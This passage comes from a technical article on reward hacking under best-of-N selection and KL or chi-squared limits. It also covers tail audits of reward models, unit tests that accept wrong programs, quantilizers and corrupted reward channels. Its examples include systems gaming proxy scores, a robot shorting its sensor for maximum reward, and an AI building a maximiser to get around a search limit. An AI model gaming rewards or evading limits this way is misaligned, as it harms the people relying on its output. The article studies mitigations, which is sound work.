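The cap does not protect against errors that occur more often than about once in N outputs. In the same example, the winner's mean score is about 1.8 × √N, or 56 for a thousand candidates, and most of that may be error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that growth is slower, at most a power of log N, but only for tails lighter than a power law.

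Another theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* applies when N is very large. It concerns a system that picks a random output from those scoring above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-N does if one output in N exceeds the threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, mean true reward returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error combined with a typical true reward. Selected outputs are then no better on average than unselected ones, though with independent errors they are no worse either.

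Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 65,536 candidates, drawing true reward and error independently. For all but one error distribution, which had infinite variance, true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the score had a correlation of 0.89 with true reward on ordinary outputs. With normal errors, true reward kept rising. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it peaked between about 100 and 1,000 candidates in five of six cases, and close to the end of the range in the sixth. With the infinite-variance distribution, selection never achieved a noticeable gain. They ran only 100 trials at each N, so the peaks' locations are rough, but a correlation of 0.89 clearly did not prevent a decline.

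Compressing the scores into a bounded range is an easy remedy for KL-limited training, since bounded scores have no heavy tail. It doesn't help best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Compression also has a drawback where large values matter. For example, clipping a stock-trading system's rewards would give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward.

### Tests of two open reward models

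Evidence on whether real reward models have heavy tails is limited so far. Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They examined the models' scores because measuring the errors would require knowing the true reward. They argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed errors could produce such scores only if extreme true rewards cancelled out the extreme errors.

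On 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests were inconclusive about whether it was heavy in the strict sense. On 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic base model than random tokens, Starling's scores looked approximately normal.

Sampling reveals little about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise the mean score by about 0.02 points while diverging from Llama by 13.35 nats. Best-of-N would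 need 1.7 million candidates to diverge that much, so the gain was very small for the divergence, unlike in the example above.

This is reassuring about these two models on ordinary text, but weaker evidence about the far tail, because there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences and a better search might find higher scores. Zhang and colleagues describe a newer attack that searches over tokens and finds nonsensical text with abnormally high scores.

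Light tails also do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on true reward, perhaps because outputs with large errors have features that people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Limiting chi-squared divergence instead

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the KL limit with a limit on chi-squared divergence, which grows with the density ratio rather than its logarithm. In the power-law example, the change with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

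Their guarantee starts from the correlation r between proxy score and true reward on the base model's outputs, which must be positive. Measure both gains over the base model in standard deviations of the base model's outputs, and write χ² for the chi-squared divergence. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The proof standardises both quantities and subtracts r times true reward from the proxy score. Under the base model, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its mean after any change to the model is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from true reward.

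For best-of-N, if scores are normally distributed and r is 0.71, as in the example with equal variances of true reward and error, the guaranteed gain is positive up to N = 12 and largest at N = 4. With r = 0.9 it stays positive up to about N = 55. The calculation does not assume that the errors are normal or independent of true reward. The guarantee is therefore conservative when they are both, since true reward would then keep rising well beyond N = 12.

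The guarantee has several requirements:

- Both variances must be finite. In the power-law example the score's variance is infinite, so there is no correlation to measure. With a chance of 1/s³ the variance is finite, and raising the mean score by 1,000 takes a chi-squared divergence of at least 1.3 million, whereas any KL limit still allows it.
- The correlation must include outputs too rare to appear in a sample. An estimate from a few thousand labelled outputs can be too high if the worst errors are rarer than that.
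- The changed model may use only outputs that the base model could produce.
- The right-hand side must actually be positive. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases for every r between 0 and 1 in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

Even then, the guarantee is only that the result beats the base model on average. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as performing worse than the base model, so a policy that has lost most of an earlier gain doesn't count as reward hacking.

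They trained policies in five settings with both kinds of limit. In tasks with many steps, they also compared limits on which action the policy chooses in each situation with limits on which situations it reaches (its occupancy measure). The table gives median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For the occupancy limits, it gives the better of two variants.

| Setting | Base policy | No limit | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
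|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Training without a limit went very badly in every case. In the longer tasks, much of the improvement came from limiting occupancy, whichever divergence was used. For chatbot answers, the case closest to best-of-N, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. The researchers also used the true reward to choose each method's penalty strength, which a developer usually can't do.

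The advantage is clearer when scores are heavy-tailed. Zhang and colleagues raised proxy scores to powers of 6, 8 and 10, keeping their signs and therefore their order, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under penalties from the Rényi family, including the one equivalent to chi-squared, it generally rose and then levelled off.

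*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) argues that the method of Laidlaw and colleagues optimises one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee across all proxies with the same correlation. Its alternative method trains against the worst proxy that the correlation allows and had better worst-case results in several environments.

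## Auditing the highest-scoring outputs to set the number of candidates

Capping the number of candidates, N, limits how often selection can reach a rare scoring error, but a developer still has to choose N. To do this, Gui and colleagues take outputs whose correctness they can check, rank them by proxy score, and see whether the highest-scoring ones are better or worse than average. If they are worse, the remedy is a smaller N.

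### From the calibration curve to the value of N

As before, u is an output's rank by proxy score among the base model's outputs, from 0 to 1. The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true reward of outputs at rank u. With a good proxy score, Q(u) rises all the way to u = 1.

Let V(N) be the mean true reward of the best-of-N winner. The winner's rank has the density N u^(N−1) derived earlier. Winning depends only on ranks, so a winner at rank u still has an average true reward of Q(u). Averaging over the winner's possible ranks gives

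V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

The identity suits an audit well because one curve gives the result for every N. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that it is not new.

Suppose Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile and 0 above it, so that the score works well on 99% of outputs and the top 1% are worthless. Then

V(N) = ∫₀^0.99 N u^N du = N/(N+1) × 0.99^(N+1)

A single random draw has an average true reward of 0.49. Choosing the highest-scoring of N outputs raises the average to at most 0.814, at N = 9 and N = 10. From N = 69 onwards, the chosen output is worse on average than a random draw, and at N = 100 it averages 0.36. If every output's true reward is exactly the curve's value at its rank, this score still orders 98% of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would give little warning of the decline.

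The peak comes early, when the winner has only about a 10% chance of being worthless, because by then extra candidates add little value on the sound part of the curve. If the worthless outputs make up the top fraction δ, the ratio V(N+1)/V(N) is (1−δ)(N+1)²/(N(N+2)), which equals 1 when N + 1 = 1/√δ. If the fault is a hundred times rarer, the peak therefore comes at only about ten times as many candidates.

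### What one more candidate is worth

An extra candidate changes the outcome only if it outranks the current winner. The expected change in true reward is then the difference in Q between the two ranks, which is the sum of all the small rises and falls of the curve between them. A rise or fall at rank u counts if the N existing candidates all lie below u and the new one lies above it. This has probability u^N (1−u), so

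V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1−u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the small change in the curve at u. The weight u^N (1−u) is largest at u = N/(N+1), which is the 90th percentile for N = 9 and the 99th for N = 99. In the example, the tenth candidate gains 0.0090 from the rising part of the curve and loses 0.0090 from the drop at the 99th percentile, which is why N = 9 and N = 10 tie.

If the curve rises up to some rank u* and falls after it, V(N) has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first N where another candidate no longer helps. Dividing the formula by u*^N doesn't change its sign. Each rise below u* then has a weight containing (u/u*)^N, which shrinks as N grows, while the weights on the falls above u* grow. Once the falls outweigh the rises, they do so for every larger N.

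For curves with several turns, Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) never has more turning points than Q. The proof treats N as a continuous variable and uses the same rescaling. Let c be the last turning point of Q. Dividing the value of an extra candidate by c^N and differentiating with respect to N multiplies the change in Q at each u by log(u/c), which is negative below c and positive above it. This reverses every change below c, so the last two stretches of the curve now count in the same direction and there is one fewer alternation. By Rolle's theorem, a function has at most one more zero than its derivative. Repeating the step until no alternations are left therefore shows that the value of an extra candidate changes sign no more often than Q turns.

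A fall in V(N) thus always has a matching fall in Q, but a small dip in the middle of the Q curve can leave V(N) rising throughout. Averaging over prompts also complicates the stopping rule. If the curve for easy prompts peaks at a low rank and the curve for hard prompts peaks at a high one, the average can have two peaks, and stopping at the first may miss a better N.

### Which errors bend the curve down

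The heavy-tail results in the previous section allowed for unlimited true reward, but true reward often has a maximum, as when an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose half the answers are right, with true reward 1, and the rest are wrong, with true reward 0. The score is the true reward plus an independent error with density p. A right answer with score s has an error of s−1 and a wrong one has an error of s, so the odds that an answer with score s is right are p(s−1)/p(s). The table shows how these odds change, as percentages, for three kinds of independent error and one kind that depends on true reward.

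| Scoring error | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 if right and 2 if wrong | 67% | 45% | 2% | under 0.1% |

*Share of right answers among those with score s, when half of all answers are right.*

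A normal density falls ever more steeply as the error grows, so a very high score is much easier to reach for a right answer than for a wrong one. A Laplace density falls by the same factor with every extra point of error, so being right multiplies the odds by a constant, here e, and the curve reaches a plateau. For a heavy-tailed error, the densities at s and s−1 become almost equal at high scores, and an extreme score is no longer evidence of correctness. In the last row, the errors are normal but wider for wrong answers, so almost all extreme scores belong to wrong answers and best-of-N can do worse than random choice.

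Gui and colleagues prove the same pattern for any bounded true reward. With independent errors, the end of the calibration curve approaches the maximum true reward if the errors are normal, a plateau above the base model's average if they are Laplace, and the base model's average if they are heavy-tailed. If the errors are normal but their width varies with true reward, the curve approaches the level of true reward with the widest errors. V(N) tends to the same limits. They also prove that if the errors are independent and the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, V(N) never falls, whatever the distribution of true reward. For any other density of independent errors, some two-valued true reward makes the calibration curve fall somewhere.

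When outputs are either right or wrong and scoring errors follow a Student's t distribution, the best number of candidates, N, is 5, 11 or about 23 for 1, 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, respectively. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes the best N, although it lowers the peak accuracy. With normally distributed errors, increasing N always helps, but the share of selected outputs that are wrong falls more slowly than any power of N.

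Simulations with up to 512 candidates and a uniformly distributed true reward agreed with the theory. In every setting with Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's true reward eventually fell as candidates were added. With 2.5 degrees, raising the correlation between score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak only from 12 candidates to 32, and reduced the loss by N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. A better score on ordinary outputs therefore delayed and reduced the decline but did not remove it. When normal errors were largest on bad outputs, the loss reached 1.94 standard deviations, which made the winner worse than a random draw. One of the failing scores in that group had a rank accuracy (the share of pairs ordered correctly) of 83%.

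### Why a test cannot vouch for a larger N

With 30 degrees of freedom, the simulated curve was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the base average. Anyone who looked only at the simulation would have concluded that more search was safe.

No finite test can avoid this problem. Suppose the calibration curve changes only in its top fraction δ. The highest-scoring of N candidates falls in that part with probability 1 − (1−δ)^N, which is at most Nδ, so V(N) changes by at most Nδ times the range of true reward. For any test that goes up to K candidates, a small enough δ makes this change too small to detect. But when N is much larger than 1/δ, the changed part determines V(N) almost completely.

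The boiler letters with an invented regulation are a fault of this kind, since one is rarely selected from ten drafts but usually is from ten thousand. The same can happen when almost all errors are normally distributed and a tiny proportion come from a heavy-tailed distribution. Any such proportion, however small, brings the curve back to the base average as N grows. Testing on more prompts gives a more precise estimate of V(N) for N up to K, but justifying an N above K requires more candidates per prompt or an assumption about the errors.

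### What the audit found in 13 reward models

Gui and colleagues applied the audit to PPE, a public benchmark with 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts per task. Its five tasks are competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, a broad knowledge exam, Python programming and instruction following. Four language models wrote the responses, and each has a correctness label. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, which gives 65 pairings of task and reward model. For each pairing, the researchers computed a tail excess, which is the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring of the 32 minus the share among all 32.

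The tail excess was negative in six pairings, all of them in programming.

| Reward model (programming task) | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Fall in correctness from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
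| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Four of the others did best at N = 1, so choosing with them was worse than picking a program at random. This is a different problem from over-optimisation, because these four put fewer than half of pairs in the right order and so were already poor at judging ordinary programs. Selecting less aggressively with them would not have helped, short of not selecting at all.

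In tests by Kwa and colleagues, the scores of the reward model Starling-7B looked approximately normal on short texts. This doesn't conflict with the result on programs, which are a different kind of text. But together the results suggest that light-tailed scores on one kind of output are only weak evidence of light-tailed scores on another.

The result also depended on which base model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the sign varied between base models for the other five reward models too. An N that is safe for one base model may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and task.

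Wrong programs near the top of the ranking tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, more often had valid syntax and a docstring (a short description of what a function does), and less often included examples or assertions. All six reward models scored the same pool of programs, so the six results aren't independent. They also don't show that polish caused the high scores.

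In mathematics, selecting from up to 256 answers per problem caused no statistically clear fall in accuracy with any of four reward models, when each received the question and answer in the usual format. Qwen2.5-7B generated the answers to 500 competition problems and 1,319 school problems. With the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy began to decline only after 400 solutions per problem, so a test that stopped at 256 would have missed that decline.

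In mathematics, the only clear failure occurred when the Tulu-3 8B reward model received the answers without the questions, formatted as user messages. Correctness peaked at N = 4 and was six percentage points lower at N = 256. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, correctness no longer clearly fell. The unusual format may therefore have contributed more to the failure than the missing question did.

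### How much a cap gains, and what else predicts the failures

To test a cap on fresh data, Gui and colleagues split each pairing's prompts into two halves. If the tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the N between 1 and 32 that worked best on that half. Otherwise, they kept N = 32. They measured the result on the other half, then repeated this with the halves swapped.

Compared with best-of-32, this raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.0085 over all 65 pairings. Essentially all of that gain came from the six pairings with a negative tail excess, where the average gain was 0.092. After correction for the number of tests, the gain remained statistically significant for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron. Soft best-of-N, tuned on the same halves, gained 0.0068 over all pairings and 0.092 on those six, so the hard cap had no real advantage.

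A cap chosen on one half gave a clear benefit on the other in only nine of 130 cases. When one of those nine was paired at random with one of the other 121, the tail excess correctly predicted which would benefit in 98.3% of pairs, and ordinary rank accuracy did so in 97.2%. There are too few positive cases for that difference to be meaningful. The spread of the highest scores was right in only 36% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. A long upper tail of scores doesn't show whether the answers in it are right or wrong.

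The tail audit should have its greatest advantage when a score is good in general but bad at the top. The simulations included such scores, but the benchmark did not, because its six bad tails came from reward models that ranked programs poorly throughout. Measuring rank accuracy on the same programs would have revealed almost the same problems. But the audit also estimates V(N) for every N up to 32, which gives developers a specific cap on the number of candidates.

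However, like rank accuracy, it needs labelled outcomes. Labels are easy to get where an answer key or a program can supply them. For the letters to a landlord, someone would have to read thousands of drafts and identify any made-up regulations.

### When the check itself accepts wrong answers

Developers can also use an automatic check as the selector. For example, they often get working code from a language model by generating programs until one passes a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when incorrect programs can also pass the tests.

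A pass-or-fail test gives only two scores, so its calibration curve on a given task is a single step. The upper level of the step is the share of passing programs that are correct. More attempts bring the result closer to that level and can never take it higher. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If a program passes with probability s, and is both correct and passes with probability a, then the chance of ending up with a correct program is

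S(N) = (a/s) × (1 − (1−s)^N)

The first factor is the chance that a passing program is correct, and it sets the ceiling on the success rate. The second is the chance that at least one of N programs passes. If the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, a base model that gets a task right 30% of the time has a ceiling of 81%, and one that gets it right 5% of the time has a ceiling of 34%. A stronger model that succeeds 90% of the time on its first attempt beats both, however many programs they generate.

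With graded scores, the corresponding limit is the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range, the end of the calibration curve. This can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. Iyengar compared a combined score from many reward models and judges with a simple accept-or-reject judgement by language models. On competition mathematics, the answer with the highest combined score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for the accept-or-reject judgement. On graduate-level science questions, it was correct only about 43% of the time, against 46% to 49% for a single accept-or-reject judgement.

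Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for code on two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They selected programs using the benchmarks' original tests, then used much more extensive tests to check which were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded every number down to an integer passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the longer tests, which included decimals. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. For several weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so they could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

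Iyengar seems to find the opposite. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o, and the rate was higher for more accurate models. Iyengar calls this a replication of the earlier finding, but it measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while the earlier study measures the share of passing programs that are wrong. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong and only 3% of GPT-4o's. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them. Like the differences between base models in the programming audit, this is a reason to repeat the measurement whenever the base model changes.

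Under this rule, more attempts never reduce the chance of a correct program, but they can do harm if delivering a wrong program is worse than delivering none. Stroebl and colleagues explain why with a model of two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and 87% of Llama's programs for them are correct. The other 42% are hard, and only 13% of its programs for them are correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Programs for easy tasks usually pass on the first attempt, so the tasks that need another attempt are mostly hard. A program that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time, one that first passes on the second attempt 42%, and one that first passes on the third 58%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to give up after two attempts.

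In the experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At still higher penalties, it was sometimes zero. Wrong programs increased much more gradually with further attempts for the Code Llama models, which made more attempts worthwhile when the penalty was low. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the slower increase.

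A small labelled sample can also guide such choices. Iyengar fitted the success formula to a pilot sample, typically 32 outputs per task, and used it to decide how many outputs to generate, which models to use, and how strictly to check the outputs. On tasks outside the pilot, the best-suited version of this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Each fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one setting.

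## Quantilizers and other limits on how hard a system searches

An audit of the highest-scoring outputs only reveals faults that someone recognises as faults. In a paper published in 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit on search that also covers harms nobody has thought of, as long as the base model rarely causes them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her paper, uses the example of a system whose only goal is to win money on the stock market. If the system always takes the most profitable plan, it may cause a market crash, because its goal doesn't include avoiding one. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, chooses at random among the plans that score well.

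### Drawing at random from the top fraction

A quantilizer with parameter q ranks the base model's possible outputs by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q by probability, and draws from that fraction with the same relative odds as the base model. With q = 0.1, it returns a typical output from the best-scoring tenth. With q = 1, it imitates the base model, and as q approaches 0, it comes close to always taking the highest-scoring output the base model can produce.

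Every output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest disappear. (An output on the boundary may keep only part of its share.) So no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of output a, meaning the harm it does that the score leaves out, and let D(a) and Q(a) be its probabilities under the base model and the quantilizer. If hidden cost is never negative, then

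Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the last sum is the base model's. Drawing from the top 10% therefore multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most 10, and drawing from the top 1% by at most 100. The proof makes no assumption about the proxy score, so the limit holds even if the most harmful outputs always score highest.

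The bound does need the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose half of the outputs have a hidden cost of 1 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 1, which counts as a cost of −1. The base model's average hidden cost is then zero, so the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.5 is twice zero, which is still zero. But if the costly half scores higher, the quantilizer picks only from that half, and its average hidden cost is 1.

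A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible when no output may become more than 1/q times as likely. It raises the probabilities of the highest-scoring outputs to that maximum, one after another, until the probabilities add up to 1. A rule that exceeds the maximum for even one output loses the guarantee, because that output might account for all the hidden harm.

Instead of coming from a language model, the base distribution could weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. A plan that lowers cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness might score well, but people would almost never propose it, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it. MIRI applies the same reasoning to delegation. A system that only needs a good-enough score can effectively get one by building a second system that maximises the score. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if such plans are very rare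 in the base distribution.

### The same guarantee for best-of-N

Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as the base model does, so by the same proof its expected hidden cost is at most N times the base model's. This limit can also be proved without using ranks. The winner is one of the N candidates, so its hidden cost can't exceed their total, which averages N times the expected hidden cost of a single draw. This holds for any way of choosing among the candidates, including one designed to pick the worst.

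The table shows how close the limit can come to the actual share of harmful outputs. The figures are for a case where one output in 10,000 is harmful and harmful outputs always score highest. The last column gives the largest share of harmful outputs that any model could produce with the same KL divergence from the base model as best-of-N.

| N | Harmful results, best-of-N | Harmful results, quantilizer with q = 1/N | KL divergence of best-of-N | Harmful results possible at that KL divergence |
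|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% | 3.6 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% | 5.9 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 8.2 | 92% |

Best-of-100 stays within a limit of 3.6 nats with a 1% chance of harm, but a model trained to the same limit could cause harm almost half the time. Capping a logarithmic measure of the shift therefore does not usefully limit rare harms, but capping the largest density ratio does.

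For the same worst-case factor, a quantilizer gets slightly higher scores than best-of-N. With q = 0.01, it always returns an output from the top 1%, whereas best-of-100 does so 63% of the time. In the earlier example with normal errors as large as the variation in true reward, the quantilizer's mean true reward would be 1.88, compared with 1.77 for best-of-100.

This small gain takes much more computation. To imitate a quantilizer by sampling, a developer can draw M candidates, keep the k with the highest scores and return one of those at random. The expected hidden cost is then at most M/k times the base model's, since the total hidden cost of the top k can't exceed that of all M. Picking at random from the best 100 of 10,000 gives the same factor as best-of-100, but takes a hundred times as much computation. According to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation,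 how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. There seems to be little need to solve it for single answers, because plain best-of-N already provides the same protection and most of the benefit.

### The base model has to be safe

The guarantee is useful only if the base model rarely produces harmful outputs. If one ordinary output in ten is harmful, a guarantee that harm will be at most 100 times as likely rules out nothing. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and works badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

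A developer can partly answer this by measuring the base model's rate of harm. If the developer checks n outputs and finds none harmful, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Keeping the chance of harm from best-of-100 below 1% requires a base rate below 1 in 10,000, which means checking about 30,000 outputs. Best-of-1,000 would require checking about 300,000. These checks don't involve the proxy score, so they remain valid when the reward model changes. A long record of ordinary use could replace some of them, if users would have noticed the harm. If a harm is unacceptable even once in a million answers, best-of-100 would require about 300 million harmless outputs, so the developer would need some other reason to trust the base model.

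### Repeated choices

Taylor also shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each choice carries its own separate harm and doesn't affect later situations, the total expected harm is still at most N times the base model's total. The problem arises when a harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps, each of which the base model takes one time in ten, independently of the others. The base model causes the disaster once in ten billion attempts. If best-of-10 chooses each step separately and the dangerous option always scores highest, each dangerous step happens 65% of the time and the disaster 1.4% of the time. The disaster is then more than 100 million times as frequent, even though each choice used only ten candidates. The same compounding can occur within one answer if a system selects it piece by piece.

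One remedy is to have the system write ten complete plans and choose among them. The factor is then ten for the whole plan, but the search improves the plan less than ten separate selections would. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead extends quantilization to Markov decision processes, in which each new situation depends only on the previous situation and action, and assumes that the hidden costs of different steps are independent. An algorithm can then find the best policy in polynomial time, so computing it isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary maximisation. But the assumption excludes the ten-step disaster, where no step does any harm without the other nine.

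### The price of a limit applied everywhere

Weaker search lowers the quality of the selected output wherever the score is sound. In the normal example, cutting N from 1,000 to 10 reduces the selected output's true reward from 2.29 to 1.09. A developer who sets one strict limit for every task loses this quality even on tasks where a bad answer does no serious harm.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The plan covers systems that exceed human abilities and favours measures that fit easily into current machine-learning practice. Its two main defences against misaligned systems are better oversight during training, and monitoring and access controls in case training fails. Neither is a general limit on how hard a system optimises. A cap on N would fit easily into current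 practice, since it takes one line of code, but a cap strict enough for the most dangerous tasks would sacrifice much of a capable system's usefulness on other tasks.

Taylor suggests reducing this drawback by limiting the quantilizer's impact only within a specified domain. Someone must then know where the serious harms are, which weakens the method's original appeal of covering harms nobody has thought of.

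### When maximisation or imitation has the better guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks which assumptions about hidden costs make a quantilizer the right choice. In his framework, performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the system can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. Demonstrations serve as the base model. He assumes their average implicit reward is at least −k, because a competent teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should still mostly do it correctly in the demonstrations.

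If implicit reward can never be positive, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Its performance is at least its mean explicit reward minus k/q. Suppose explicit rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k is 0.05. Pure imitation (q = 1) guarantees an average of −0.05, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 1.25, and one with q = 0.01 guarantees −2.33. The guarantee rises and then falls as q shrinks, although actual performance may be much better.

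The answer changes if implicit reward has no upper limit but cannot fall below some −c. The demonstrations' average may then depend on a huge hidden benefit in a few low-scoring actions. If a quantilizer drops those actions, every action it keeps could have an implicit reward of −c, and taking the highest-scoring action would be at least as good. The best guarantee therefore comes from either full maximisation or pure imitation, depending on k and c. If implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation guarantees anything.

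The choice between these assumptions depends on the task. With a school mathematics problem, the worst hidden loss is usually a wrong answer, so there is little reason to give up performance for a bound on extreme harm. An agent that trades on a stock market can do far more damage than its score reflects, which is closer to Taylor's case. Hidden benefits in low-scoring actions seem less of a concern in both examples.

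Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading explicit reward. A car that had to reach a finishing line earned reward for staying far to the right, and a one-legged robot that had to hop forwards earned reward for leaning forwards. A pinball player could earn points by trapping the ball in a corner. The quantilizers learned to copy the highest-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations. All achieved higher true reward than a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the explicit reward.

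The results against plain imitation were weaker. The narrowest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did substantially better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The abstract gives the impression of a clearer success. The theory's guarantee applied only to Pinball, so the experiments support the case against full maximisation much better than the theory of when to quantilize. The quantilizers were also neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, and they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

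### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) reach a similar rule, starting instead from an agent whose observed reward differs from its true reward in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

Without further assumptions the problem has no solution. For every world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and different corruption produces exactly the same observations. An agent can't tell which of the two it is in, and any gain in true reward in one would be an equal loss in the other. Regret is the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for its world. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half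 that of the worst possible policy.

They then assume that at most a fraction ε of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful, meaning that for any level δ, at most a fraction δ of states have true reward below δ. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with observed reward of at least δ, and stays in it.

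At least a fraction 1 − δ of states pass this threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most ε/(1 − δ). Every uncorrupted state that passes gives a true reward of at least δ. The average true reward per step is therefore at least δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ)), which is highest at δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward. Under the same assumptions, an agent that simply maximises observed reward can lose nearly all of it, because it can settle in a single corrupt state and stay there permanently.

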